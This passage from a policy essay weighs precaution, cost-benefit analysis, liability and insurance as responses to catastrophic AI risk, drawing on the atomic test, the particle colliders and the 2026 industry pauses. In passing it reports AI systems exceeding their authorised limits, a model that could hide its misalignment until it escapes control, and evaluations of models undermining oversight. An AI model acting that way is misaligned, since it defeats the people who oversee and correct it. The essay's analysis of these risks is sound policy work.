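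Posner's backwards calculation showed that doing nothing also assumes a probability, but officials may not need a precise one to decide whether to act. A modest programme of safety research could be worthwhile at both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the specialists' 3%, in which case officials could fund it without settling which figure is right. A worldwide halt to AI development would cost so much that the choice between those figures could decide whether it was justified. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore much stronger against the halt than against the research, which they too could support.

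Governments also act on unmeasured dangers in defence. Britain has kept a submarine armed with nuclear missiles at sea continuously since 1969, although nobody knows the probability of the attack it exists to deter. In 2011, American officials' estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was in a particular house in Pakistan ranged from about 40% to 95%. President Obama treated the chance as about 50% and ordered American forces to raid the house.

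Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer experts to express their fears in words, without what they call the "charade of quantification". Intelligence agencies have tried that. In 1951 American analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, a senior official, asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what probability they meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. American intelligence reports now follow a fixed scale, on which "likely" means 55% to 80%. Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus and helped to write up the tournament, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). Hickman argues that numbers make it possible to hold forecasters to account, at least for what they predict about AI progress.

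Defence is an imperfect model, however. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The United States invaded, and inspectors found no stockpiles. Intelligence analysts at least have informants, photographs and earlier wars to learn from, yet they were badly wrong about weapons whose existence inspectors could check.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

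Anyone who distrusts estimates of danger should be just as wary of estimates of safety. Suppose an expert report concludes that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the world. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the report really gives the chance of disaster *if its argument is sound*. Readers also have to allow for a mistake in the argument. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

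P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the probability if it is flawed. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed and, if so, a one in a thousand chance of disaster:

- If the argument is sound: 0.999 × one in a billion = about one in a billion.
- If the argument is flawed: one in a thousand × one in a thousand = one in a million.

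The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. The formula makes little difference to a risk that is already large, such as the specialists' 3% for AI, but it would matter a great deal if a company claimed that its new model had only a one in a billion chance of killing everyone.

A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that medical journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones do. The flaw may be in the arithmetic, the model of the particular case or the underlying theory. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His figure was about a hundred times too low, partly because nobody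 yet knew that radioactivity produces heat.

If an estimate of one in a billion is mistaken, the true risk could be much higher but only slightly lower, whereas a mistake in an estimate near 50% could just as easily go either way. One objection to the formula is that it would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's one in a billion should stand, the overall estimate is still about one in ten million.

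The method's main weakness is that nobody can measure P(X|not A), the probability of X if the argument is flawed. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The result is therefore still a guess, but officials can use the formula to see what they would have to believe to accept a very small probability.

### Could the first atomic test have ignited the air?

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller told colleagues at Berkeley that an atomic explosion might fuse nitrogen in the air, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction around the world. Hans Bethe soon found mistakes in Teller's assumptions, and the project went on. The scientists kept returning to the question until the test in July 1945, when Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would burn up the atmosphere.

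The best-known written assessment is a secret report of August 1946, a year after the test, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller himself. They compared the energy that hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation. The losses were always larger, even when they assumed that nitrogen reacted far more readily than they expected, but at extreme temperatures the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. No bomb then under consideration could heat the air that much, and they concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They added that their argument was complex, lacked good experimental support and needed further work.

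The people who checked this reasoning, chiefly Bethe, worked on the bomb themselves. Secrecy kept outside scientists from reviewing the reasoning, and neither Congress nor the public knew the question existed.

The 1946 report gives no probability to put into the formula. In a 1959 article, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later denied that anyone had calculated such a chance. Even so, the limit helps show what the decision required. If the safety argument had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of ignition given a flaw had to be below about 0.3%.

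The large margin at the temperatures the bomb could reach was a good reason to think it would not ignite the atmosphere. But weapons physicists could make serious mistakes about fusion. In 1954, designers from the same laboratory, Los Alamos, expected the Castle Bravo test in the Pacific to yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. They had left out the contribution of one form of lithium in the bomb. The fallout contaminated inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Even though the physicists turned out to be right about the 1945 test, it would have been sensible to measure how nitrogen reacts and have a separate team repeat the calculation beforehand.

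### The colliders

Particle colliders smash pieces of atoms together at nearly the speed of light. Before one opened at Brookhaven, near New York, in 2000, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. The laboratory's director asked four physicists, led by Robert Jaffe, to review this and other fears. They offered reassurance, pointing out that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon.

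Another team, including physicists from the European laboratory CERN, put the risk of disaster from strange matter below two in a billion for each year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, far more than the risk it reported. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion a year. The episode supports both sides, because experts had missed a real flaw and the flaw turned out not to matter.

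Some people also feared that CERN's Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border, would create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. In 2008 a safety group of five physicists, four of them at CERN, concluded that there was no danger. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, whose members come from outside the laboratory, endorsed the group's report after having five physicists, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, review it.

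The most detailed analysis of black holes that a particle collider might make, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, gives several reasons to think they would be harmless. Established physics implies that such a black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not, it should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would long ago have made similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, both of which have survived. If black holes lasted and also lost their charge, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. A mistake in one of these arguments therefore need not make the conclusion wrong.

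Ord and colleagues admired this structure but did not think the report should settle the question. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the experiment, then with 6.5 billion people alive in 2008, the risk of destroying the Earth would have to be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if the safety case had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They asked for a group that included more than theoretical physicists to make the case that this chance was that low. They also suggested having one team assess the risk and a rival team look for errors in the first team's work.

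The evidence from cosmic rays and old stars partly meets this demand, because it does not depend on black holes evaporating as theory predicts. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>-40</sup> at an Oxford conference. The evidence does not justify that figure, because nobody can be that confident of having made no mistake.

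### The collider in court

In March 2008 Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, filed a lawsuit in Hawaii against the US Department of Energy, CERN and others to stop the Large Hadron Collider. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case that September for lack of jurisdiction, as Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* reported. A group of physicists, including two Nobel laureates, then asked the appeal court to uphold the dismissal. The Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), which filed their brief, says the physicists believed Wagner and Sancho had misrepresented their views as support for the lawsuit.

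The Ninth Circuit appeal court ruled against Wagner in August 2010, in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al*. To sue in an American federal court, people must show that they face a credible threat of harm, that the defendant's conduct causes it, and that the court could put it right. The judges held that a "speculative fear of future harm" was not enough. They added that a ruling in Wagner's favour would not have stopped the collider, because the US government was only an observer at CERN and did not control it, and Wagner had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit.

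The second reason is hard to fault, since an American court could do little about a European laboratory. The first is more troubling, because Wagner had to show a credible threat before the court would examine the evidence, and the dispute was about whether the threat was credible. Johnson (2009) notes in *The Black Hole Case* that CERN also has legal immunity in France and Switzerland, and that no court had ruled on whether the collider was safe. Nearly every expert witness would have had a personal stake in the case, because the ruling could affect their career in physics or, if the critics were right, their survival.

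Johnson thinks judges could still examine such a case without settling the physics. They could ask whether the theory behind the safety argument might be wrong, whether the scientists might have made mistakes, whether those in charge had been credulous or negligent, and whether anyone had a reason to be biased. In CERN's case, a judge might have noted that the laboratory employed most of the people who wrote its safety report, and considered how independent the outside reviewers were.

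## Does the precautionary principle give better guidance?

Wagner had to show a credible threat before an American court would consider the physics, whereas some versions of the precautionary principle would have required CERN to show that its collider was safe. The principle goes back to German environmental policy of the 1970s. In 2002 John Graham, then head of the US Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, told a conference that the US government considered a universal precautionary principle mythical, "like a unicorn". But at least fourteen international documents contained some version of the principle when the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised it in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003).

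Graham had a point, because people use the name for rules that demand quite different things.

### Three rules with one name

The mildest rule comes from the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It states that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". Canada has copied this wording into its environmental protection act. Applied to AI, the same rule would mean that a government could not refuse to fund safety research merely because experts disagree about the risk of extinction, but could refuse if the research cost too much for what it was likely to achieve.

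The *Wingspread Statement*, which scientists, officials, lawyers and activists drew up at a 1998 meeting in Wisconsin, requires more. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not, and leaves out the words "cost-effective". It also puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public", but does not specify how much proof is enough. Drug companies can run clinical trials, but there is no agreed equivalent for showing that an AI system will not escape human control.

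Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, is the most exact of the three. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), Sunstein quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A pays $100 or gets you shot, and option B pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Maximin picks B because being slapped is less bad than being shot. The rule needs only a ranking of the outcomes, not their probabilities, so it looks well suited to dangers whose probability nobody can estimate. Jonas's rule of giving bad forecasts priority over good ones is similar.

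### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein argued in 2003 that strong versions of the precautionary principle lead "in no direction at all". They require officials to avoid any step that might cause harm, but every step might, including doing nothing. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market leaves some patients to die of the disease it treats. Phillips-Robins makes the same point about larger dangers. Because research on new pathogens might help stop the next pandemic or might start it, the principle, taken literally, forbids both the research and a ban on it.

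Sunstein thought people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing something better, they assume that nature is kinder than technology, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. But these habits do not always favour caution. Wiener pointed out that nobody can recall an extinction, so judging dangers by how easily they come to mind may lead people to neglect an unprecedented catastrophe, even though it leads them to exaggerate the danger of flying.

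The objection hardly affects the Rio rule, which only removes an excuse for delay, and it is weaker against the Wingspread rule than Sunstein suggests. The *Wingspread Statement* calls on decision makers to examine all the alternatives, "including no action", and somebody has to bear the burden of proof. Drug laws already put it on the manufacturer without paralysing regulators, though some patients wait longer for treatment as a result. The paralysis comes from demanding proof of safety for everything at once, including the regulation itself.

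Sunstein later argued in *Laws of Fear* for a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the most serious risks, alongside close attention to costs and benefits. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) gives three grounds for taking precautions against worst cases. People sometimes fail to appreciate how much a catastrophic loss matters, even after allowing for its low probability. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits in the distant future. And some dangers have no known probability.

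Sunstein remained wary of turning this into a general rule. In *Maximin* (2020) he called maximin "a terrible idea" for most regulation, though attractive under some conditions, including that officials cannot assign probabilities. In his 2024 article, he gives the example of a new technology that might bring benefits of $2 billion a year or a loss of $10 million. Maximin would require banning it, although a country could easily absorb the loss. A society that followed the rule for every conceivable catastrophe might also spend so much on the first few that it had nothing left for dangers that were less terrible but 90% likely. Yet he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, even if people end up taking too many precautions. AI is one of his examples.

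### When avoiding the worst makes sense

Gardiner had tried to say exactly when maximin is reasonable. His article "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006) borrows three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls:

1. The people choosing have no reliable way to assign probabilities to the outcomes.
2. They care little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees them.
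3. The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

If all three conditions hold, gambling is foolish because people would be risking an intolerable outcome for gains they hardly want. Gardiner also requires that the outcomes be realistic.

Critics call maximin infinitely risk-averse, since it seems to give up any benefit to avoid the slightest chance of disaster. Phillips-Robins imagines a drug that would save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious hidden defect. Maximin would reject the drug. The example does not count against Gardiner's version, because experts have supplied a probability and so his first condition is not met. Sunstein agrees that the charge fails when the odds are unknown. He also raises the objection that the conditions risk making the rule trivial, since people should obviously remove a possible catastrophe if they would give up almost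 nothing they value by doing so. *There is no core to precaution* objects that no single rule can capture the many ways people take precautions.

Advanced AI comes close to meeting the first condition, since even the AI specialists in the forecasting tournament disagreed widely about the chance of extinction. Phillips-Robins argues that people always assign some probability, since every decision implies one. Sunstein replies that an observer could work out what odds his two Labradors seem to assign to being hurt from how they react to cars and strange noises, but that wouldn't mean the dogs knew the odds. He is right, because a government's choices may reveal what it assumes about AI without being evidence about AI itself.

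Extinction clearly meets the third condition, so the argument is mostly about the second. Gardiner thought climate change met it because the world economy could afford to stabilise emissions. Sunstein doubts this, since much more expensive energy would push many people into poverty, and he thinks that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health and wealth. A comfortable person in good health might not much mind losing these gains, especially if wellbeing has a ceiling, as in some of Jones's models, but a dying patient or a family without clean water has no acceptable minimum to protect. The condition is more plausible for a short delay than for a permanent ban, because people would give up only a few years of the gains.

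Gardiner also thought genetically modified crops met the conditions, and the philosopher Jon Elster made a similar argument against nuclear power in 1983. Sunstein observes that both examples now look out of date.

### Launch or wait?

The second condition also assumes that maximin guarantees an acceptable minimum. Suppose a government must decide whether to let a company launch a powerful AI system now or make every developer in the world wait ten years, which would be long enough to find and repair any fatal fault.

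| Choice | The AI is safe | The AI would escape control | The AI is safe, and only it could stop a coming plague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | Great gains at once | Extinction | The AI stops the plague, with great gains |
| Wait ten years | Great gains later | Developers repair the fault, with great gains later | Extinction |

If the government ignores the last column, the decision is easy. The worst result of launching is extinction, and the worst result of waiting is delayed gains. Under maximin, the government should wait, whether the chance of a fatal fault is 30% or one in a million.

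With the last column included, both choices have the same worst outcome, so maximin favours neither. The same happens if the column describes an engineered virus released by terrorists or a nuclear war that the AI might have averted. Some decision theorists break ties by comparing the next-worst outcomes. Here that would favour launching, because launching brings great gains at once in the other two columns, but few advocates of precaution would welcome that result.

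So maximin supports delay only if delay itself carries no extinction risk. Even if there is no plague, a company that waits alone still faces that risk, because a rival may launch a system with the same fault.

### Repairs

One way to repair the principle is to consider only realistic dangers. Otherwise anyone could block a precaution by inventing a catastrophe that it might cause. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster writes that all scholars of the subject seem to agree on this restriction. He defends a version of the principle for climate decisions that cost-benefit analysis cannot settle.

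Phillips-Robins objects that setting a threshold still requires estimating probabilities. People might, for example, accept a 0.01% risk of an accident at a nuclear power station but not a 0.001% risk that a new pathogen will leak from a laboratory. Once officials have estimates, he says, they might as well do a cost-benefit analysis. But they can also ask whether scientists know of a mechanism that could cause the disaster, as the biologists who warned about mirror bacteria did. Officials can often judge this from the evidence without knowing whether the risk is 0.1% or 3%.

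The threshold should apply to both rows of the table. An engineered plague is a realistic danger, but it is much less clear that only this AI, launched within the next ten years, could stop one. Vaccines, protective equipment and wastewater monitoring would work against many pathogens. If officials remove the last column for that reason, maximin favours waiting again. But the decision then depends on which scenarios they find believable, and maximin gives them no way to judge that.

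The philosopher Daniel Steel proposed a second repair, *proportionality*, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). Its first part, *consistency*, means that a version of the principle may not recommend a precaution that it would also forbid. Its second part, *efficiency*, means choosing the least damaging precaution that passes this test. Suppose a government has a rule restricting any activity that could plausibly, on scientific grounds, cause a catastrophe. If a permanent worldwide ban on AI might itself lead to catastrophe, perhaps because enforcing it would require a world dictatorship, the rule also counts against the ban. Independent testing before launch has no obvious path to catastrophe, so it passes. If a year of testing protected people as well as a ten-year halt, efficiency would favour the testing.

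Steel's consistency test is a good answer to Sunstein's objection that the precautionary principle leads to paralysis, because it rules out self-defeating precautions. It is less useful when every option could plausibly lead to catastrophe. Governments then have to compare the risks, as Wiener recommends.

Ord's estimate of a 3% risk from engineered pandemics this century is about 0.03% a year if spread evenly. On the generous assumption that a successful AI would remove all of that risk, waiting ten years for it would add 0.3 percentage points. If the wait also cut the danger from the AI itself from 1% to 0.5%, the total risk would fall from 1% to 0.8%, and waiting would be safer. If it cut the danger only to 0.8%, the total would rise to 1.1%. A one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the AI risk by more than 0.03 points.

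Unlike maximin, this comparison gives an answer, but it needs the probabilities that maximin was supposed to do without. Those probabilities are no more reliable here than in the cost-benefit calculations. Still, the comparison shows that someone who objects on safety grounds to even a short delay would have to believe either that safety research achieves almost nothing in a year or that the other dangers are much larger than Ord thinks.

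### Precaution in law

In 1976 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the EPA's first general limits on lead in petrol. The evidence that lead from exhaust fumes harmed people was still disputed, but the court held that the law let the agency act on a significant risk without proof of harm. Four years later the same court upheld a limit on lead in the air. It refused to make the agency show a medical consensus that the effects were "clearly harmful to health" (quoted in Sunstein).

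Precaution allowed the EPA to start removing lead from petrol before the science was settled, and a cost-benefit analysis later helped it decide how much to remove. In 1985 the agency decided to cut most of the lead that remained, estimating that this would cost about $600 million in the following year and bring benefits several times as large. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters, and the removal of lead from petrol was a major cause.

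European law explicitly refers to the precautionary principle. In 2013 the European Commission restricted three neonicotinoids, insecticides that can harm bees, after the EU's food safety authority found high risks from some uses and too little data to judge others. In 2018 it extended the restrictions to all outdoor crops. Bees became less exposed to these chemicals, but the benefit to wild bees is hard to measure because disease, weather and habitat loss also affect them. Some oilseed rape growers lost crops to flea beetles, and some sprayed older insecticides instead, which had their own risks.

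The manufacturers sued, and in May 2018 the EU's General Court upheld the 2013 restrictions. On the same day it struck down most of the limits on another insecticide, fipronil, because the Commission had not first assessed what effects those limits would have. So under European law, an authority that invokes precaution still has to consider the drawbacks of its restrictions.

In both cases, precaution changes who must prove what and how much doubt an authority may act on, but it does not replace cost-benefit analysis. Changing who must prove what could matter a great deal for AI, because a company knows far more about its system than the public does and, under ordinary rules, can profit from leaving the dangers unexamined. If the company had to show that its system was safe enough, it would have a reason to look for those dangers. Some proposed AI laws would impose this requirement.

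A burden of proof still doesn't determine how strict officials should be or how much they should spend. Phillips-Robins points out that no policy can rule out a pandemic, so a rule against the worst outcome provides little more guidance than "Do something!" Sunstein suggests that officials compare how much worse the worst outcome is than the others with how much people would lose by avoiding it. They can often make this rough comparison without reliable probabilities. It easily justifies a few months of independent testing before a launch. A permanent ban would sacrifice far more, so its supporters would need better evidence about how likely the catastrophe is.

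## Can liability, insurance and self-restraint hold private developers back?

Cost-benefit analysis and precaution both depend on officials who are willing to act. Liability can work without them, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has its own reason to be careful. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1% chance each year of a leak that would do $50 million of damage. Its owner would pay an average of $500,000 a year for the damage, so the owner gains by spending $200,000 a year on equipment that prevents the leak, even if no regulator knows the equipment exists.

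### A company can lose only what it owns

The incentive to take care weakens once the damage could exceed the company's assets. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Shavell (1986) pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that does $100,000 of harm to others the same as one that does $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage and spend too little on making it safe.

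Suppose that an AI company worth $1 trillion is about to launch a system with a 1% chance of killing all 330 million Americans. The expected loss is about $39 trillion at the Transportation Department's value of $11.8 million per life. The company cannot lose more than its $1 trillion, so its expected liability is at most $10 billion, roughly a four-thousandth of the expected harm. If the launch would add $50 billion to the company's value, liability would not deter it. Nor would liability make it worth spending $15 billion on a repair that removed the whole risk. If the system would kill everyone, the expected liability would be zero because no court would be left to award damages.

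The company's founders would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful that this arithmetic leaves out. But people's fear of their own death doesn't increase with the number of others who would die. Everest climbers accept roughly a 1% risk of death, and a founder with the same attitude would impose that risk on everyone.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it took too little care, than under strict liability, which makes it pay however careful it was. Suppose an $8 billion safety programme would halve the 1% risk. Under strict liability, the programme would save the company only $5 billion in expected damages, so the company would not buy it. Under a negligence rule, a company that adopted the programme would owe nothing even if disaster followed, so it would save the full $10 billion and have a financial reason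 to buy the programme.

A court can apply the negligence rule only if it knows what proper care is. It can consult engineering codes for a power station, but there is no agreed equivalent for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The law professor Gabriel Weil therefore prefers strict liability. His online essay *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* argues that American law on AI accidents has two main weaknesses. Victims must prove negligence, and courts can rarely award large punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss.

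### Charging for near misses

If nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe, courts would have to award them beforehand. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes doing this through punitive damages for smaller accidents. According to an article published by LawAI, an accident would qualify only if the company could pay for the harm without going bankrupt and the way the accident happened suggested that it could easily have been a disaster too large to insure.

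Suppose a fault in an AI system could cause a $10 trillion disaster, and the same fault is 1,000 times as likely to cause a minor accident. If courts added $10 billion to the damages for each minor accident, the company's expected extra payments would equal the expected cost of the disaster. It would make those payments while there were still courts to award damages and victims to receive them. This would give the company good reason to look for the fault before launch.

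When the disaster is extinction, the damages become too large for any company to pay. The lives of 330 million Americans, at $11.8 million each, are worth about $3,900 trillion. If minor accidents were 1,000 times as likely as that disaster, the company would have to pay $3.9 trillion for each one, and a company worth $1 trillion would again be judgment-proof. Judges and juries would also have to estimate the ratio of minor accidents to disasters, and they have no better way to do this than the forecasters who disagree about extinction. American law also leaves little room for such awards, since the Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should seldom be ten or more times the victim's actual loss.

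The proposal also depends on minor accidents happening first. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a drug company's AI that reveals its misalignment while the harm is still limited. A system that understood its situation better might serve its users faithfully until it had a chance to escape human control. Weil concedes that his scheme can deter large disasters only if smaller, more likely ones accompany them. Another objection is that companies would learn to prevent the embarrassing small accidents without reducing the larger danger. Weil would increase the damages when the precautions that would have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the risk of the large one. This principle is right, but a court would need to understand the system very well to apply it.

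The Hugging Face breach is close to the kind of accident Weil has in mind, because it did little harm but suggested that much worse was possible. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The case will test how much existing law can do about a company whose systems have misbehaved without causing a catastrophe.

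### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

A government could instead require every developer to insure against the harm it might cause, so that the company pays for the danger in advance through its premiums, whatever its assets. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to improve care only when insurers can observe how careful their customers are. Otherwise it can make customers less careful, because the insurer pays for their mistakes. Insurers would find it much harder to check whether a company has trained an AI system to behave well when nobody is watching than to check whether a factory has sprinklers.

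*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI harms that have occurred so far, but that insurers are adding exclusions as losses mount. Catastrophic risks are even harder to insure.

The United States faced a similar difficulty with nuclear power in the 1950s. Companies did not want to build reactors if one accident could ruin them, and insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the companies' liability and set up a system to pay claims. Each reactor site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all American commercial reactors must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, bringing the total to roughly $16 billion. Above that amount the companies owe nothing, and Congress has to decide how to help the victims.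 *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that the cap helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the harm.

Removing the cap on liability would not necessarily help. Japanese law put no limit on what the owner of the Fukushima power station owed after the 2011 disaster, but required it to carry only ¥120 billion of cover. The company has since paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, and it could do so only because the government set up a fund to keep it solvent.

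In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes applying the American model to frontier AI. Developers would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have, and would have to insure against them. Trout's best argument is that when a danger is large and uncertain, the most successful developers are likely to be those who most underestimate it, a version of what economists call the winner's curse. A premium replaces the developer's guess with an insurer's, and insurers tend to charge more when they are unsure.

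Trout also expects insurers to pool their money, inspect laboratories and pay for safety research. The nuclear industry gives some support for this. Reactor owners have reason to watch one another because they share the bill for an accident, and their joint safety institute inspects plants. When a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and both executives lost their jobs as a result.

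The cap is the scheme's weak point when the worst outcome is extinction. Trout suggests that a limit far above $200 billion would probably reduce AI development without making it more careful, but less development may be what the public needs if the technology might kill everyone. Trout also assumes that the cap would be well above what the company could pay without insurance. That was reasonable for most AI start-ups in 2024 but is wrong for a company worth $1 trillion. A fair premium for $200 billion of cover against a 1% risk is $2 billion, a fifth of the $10 billion expected loss that the company would face with no cap and no insurance. Trout offers the scheme only for disasters that insurers could pay for and does not claim it could replace regulation. Within those limits it is a good idea, because a system that could kill thousands of people may share faults with one that could kill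 everyone.

### One mistaken company is enough

Where the risk is extinction, much therefore depends on whether developers choose to hold back. Even well-meaning companies may fail to do so. Imagine five companies that could each launch the same fatal system. Each tests it honestly and has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one launches it. With ten companies, that chance rises to 65%. The most optimistic company decides for everyone, and it is also the most likely to be mistaken. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the *unilateralist's curse* in a 2016 article.

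If one of the five companies stops altogether, the chance of disaster falls only from 41% to 34%. If all five share their results and nobody launches unless at least three think the system safe, it falls below 1%. These figures assume that the companies err independently. If they all rely on the same tests, they will tend to be wrong together, and a vote will protect them much less. But if any one company could block the others, an overcautious company could stop a safe and useful system.

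Competition also pushes developers to hurry. Suppose two companies could each test for a year and then launch with a 1% risk of disaster. Each thinks the risk would rise to 3% if it hurried and to 5% if its rival did. A company that expects its rival to hurry will conclude that launching first makes everyone safer. Its rival reasons the same way, so both hurry, although each would prefer that both waited.

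Anthropic's safety policy now reflects this reasoning. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The change makes sense for a company that believes its rivals are less careful. But the new policy offers the least protection when the race is close, which is when companies are most tempted to neglect safety.

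### The pauses of 2026

Six months later, OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some of their work. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and suspended some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In late September, after further incidents, OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

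These decisions are evidence against the view that competition makes restraint impossible, since OpenAI gave up a planned release even though rivals were close behind. But each company paused after its own systems had misbehaved, and decided for itself what to stop and when to resume. In that respect, the pauses were more like an airline grounding its aircraft after a crash than like the biologists' moratorium of 1974. By mid-November, OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices*, in its developer guide, was directing readers to a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

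On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for something more lasting in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. An open letter that summer, *Pacing the Frontier*, had made a similar appeal. Amodei proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, then coordination between companies, then coordination between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the proposal within hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like access".

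### What became of the promised evaluators

Anthropic has largely kept its promise to give evaluators access. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, though not to customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can remove narrowly defined confidential details from METR's reports but cannot veto the findings, and METR can publicly dispute the removals. Days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, so these terms are better than they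 might have been. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs permission to publish.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations and narrower terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests. METR will study one large training run. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some of what it learns.

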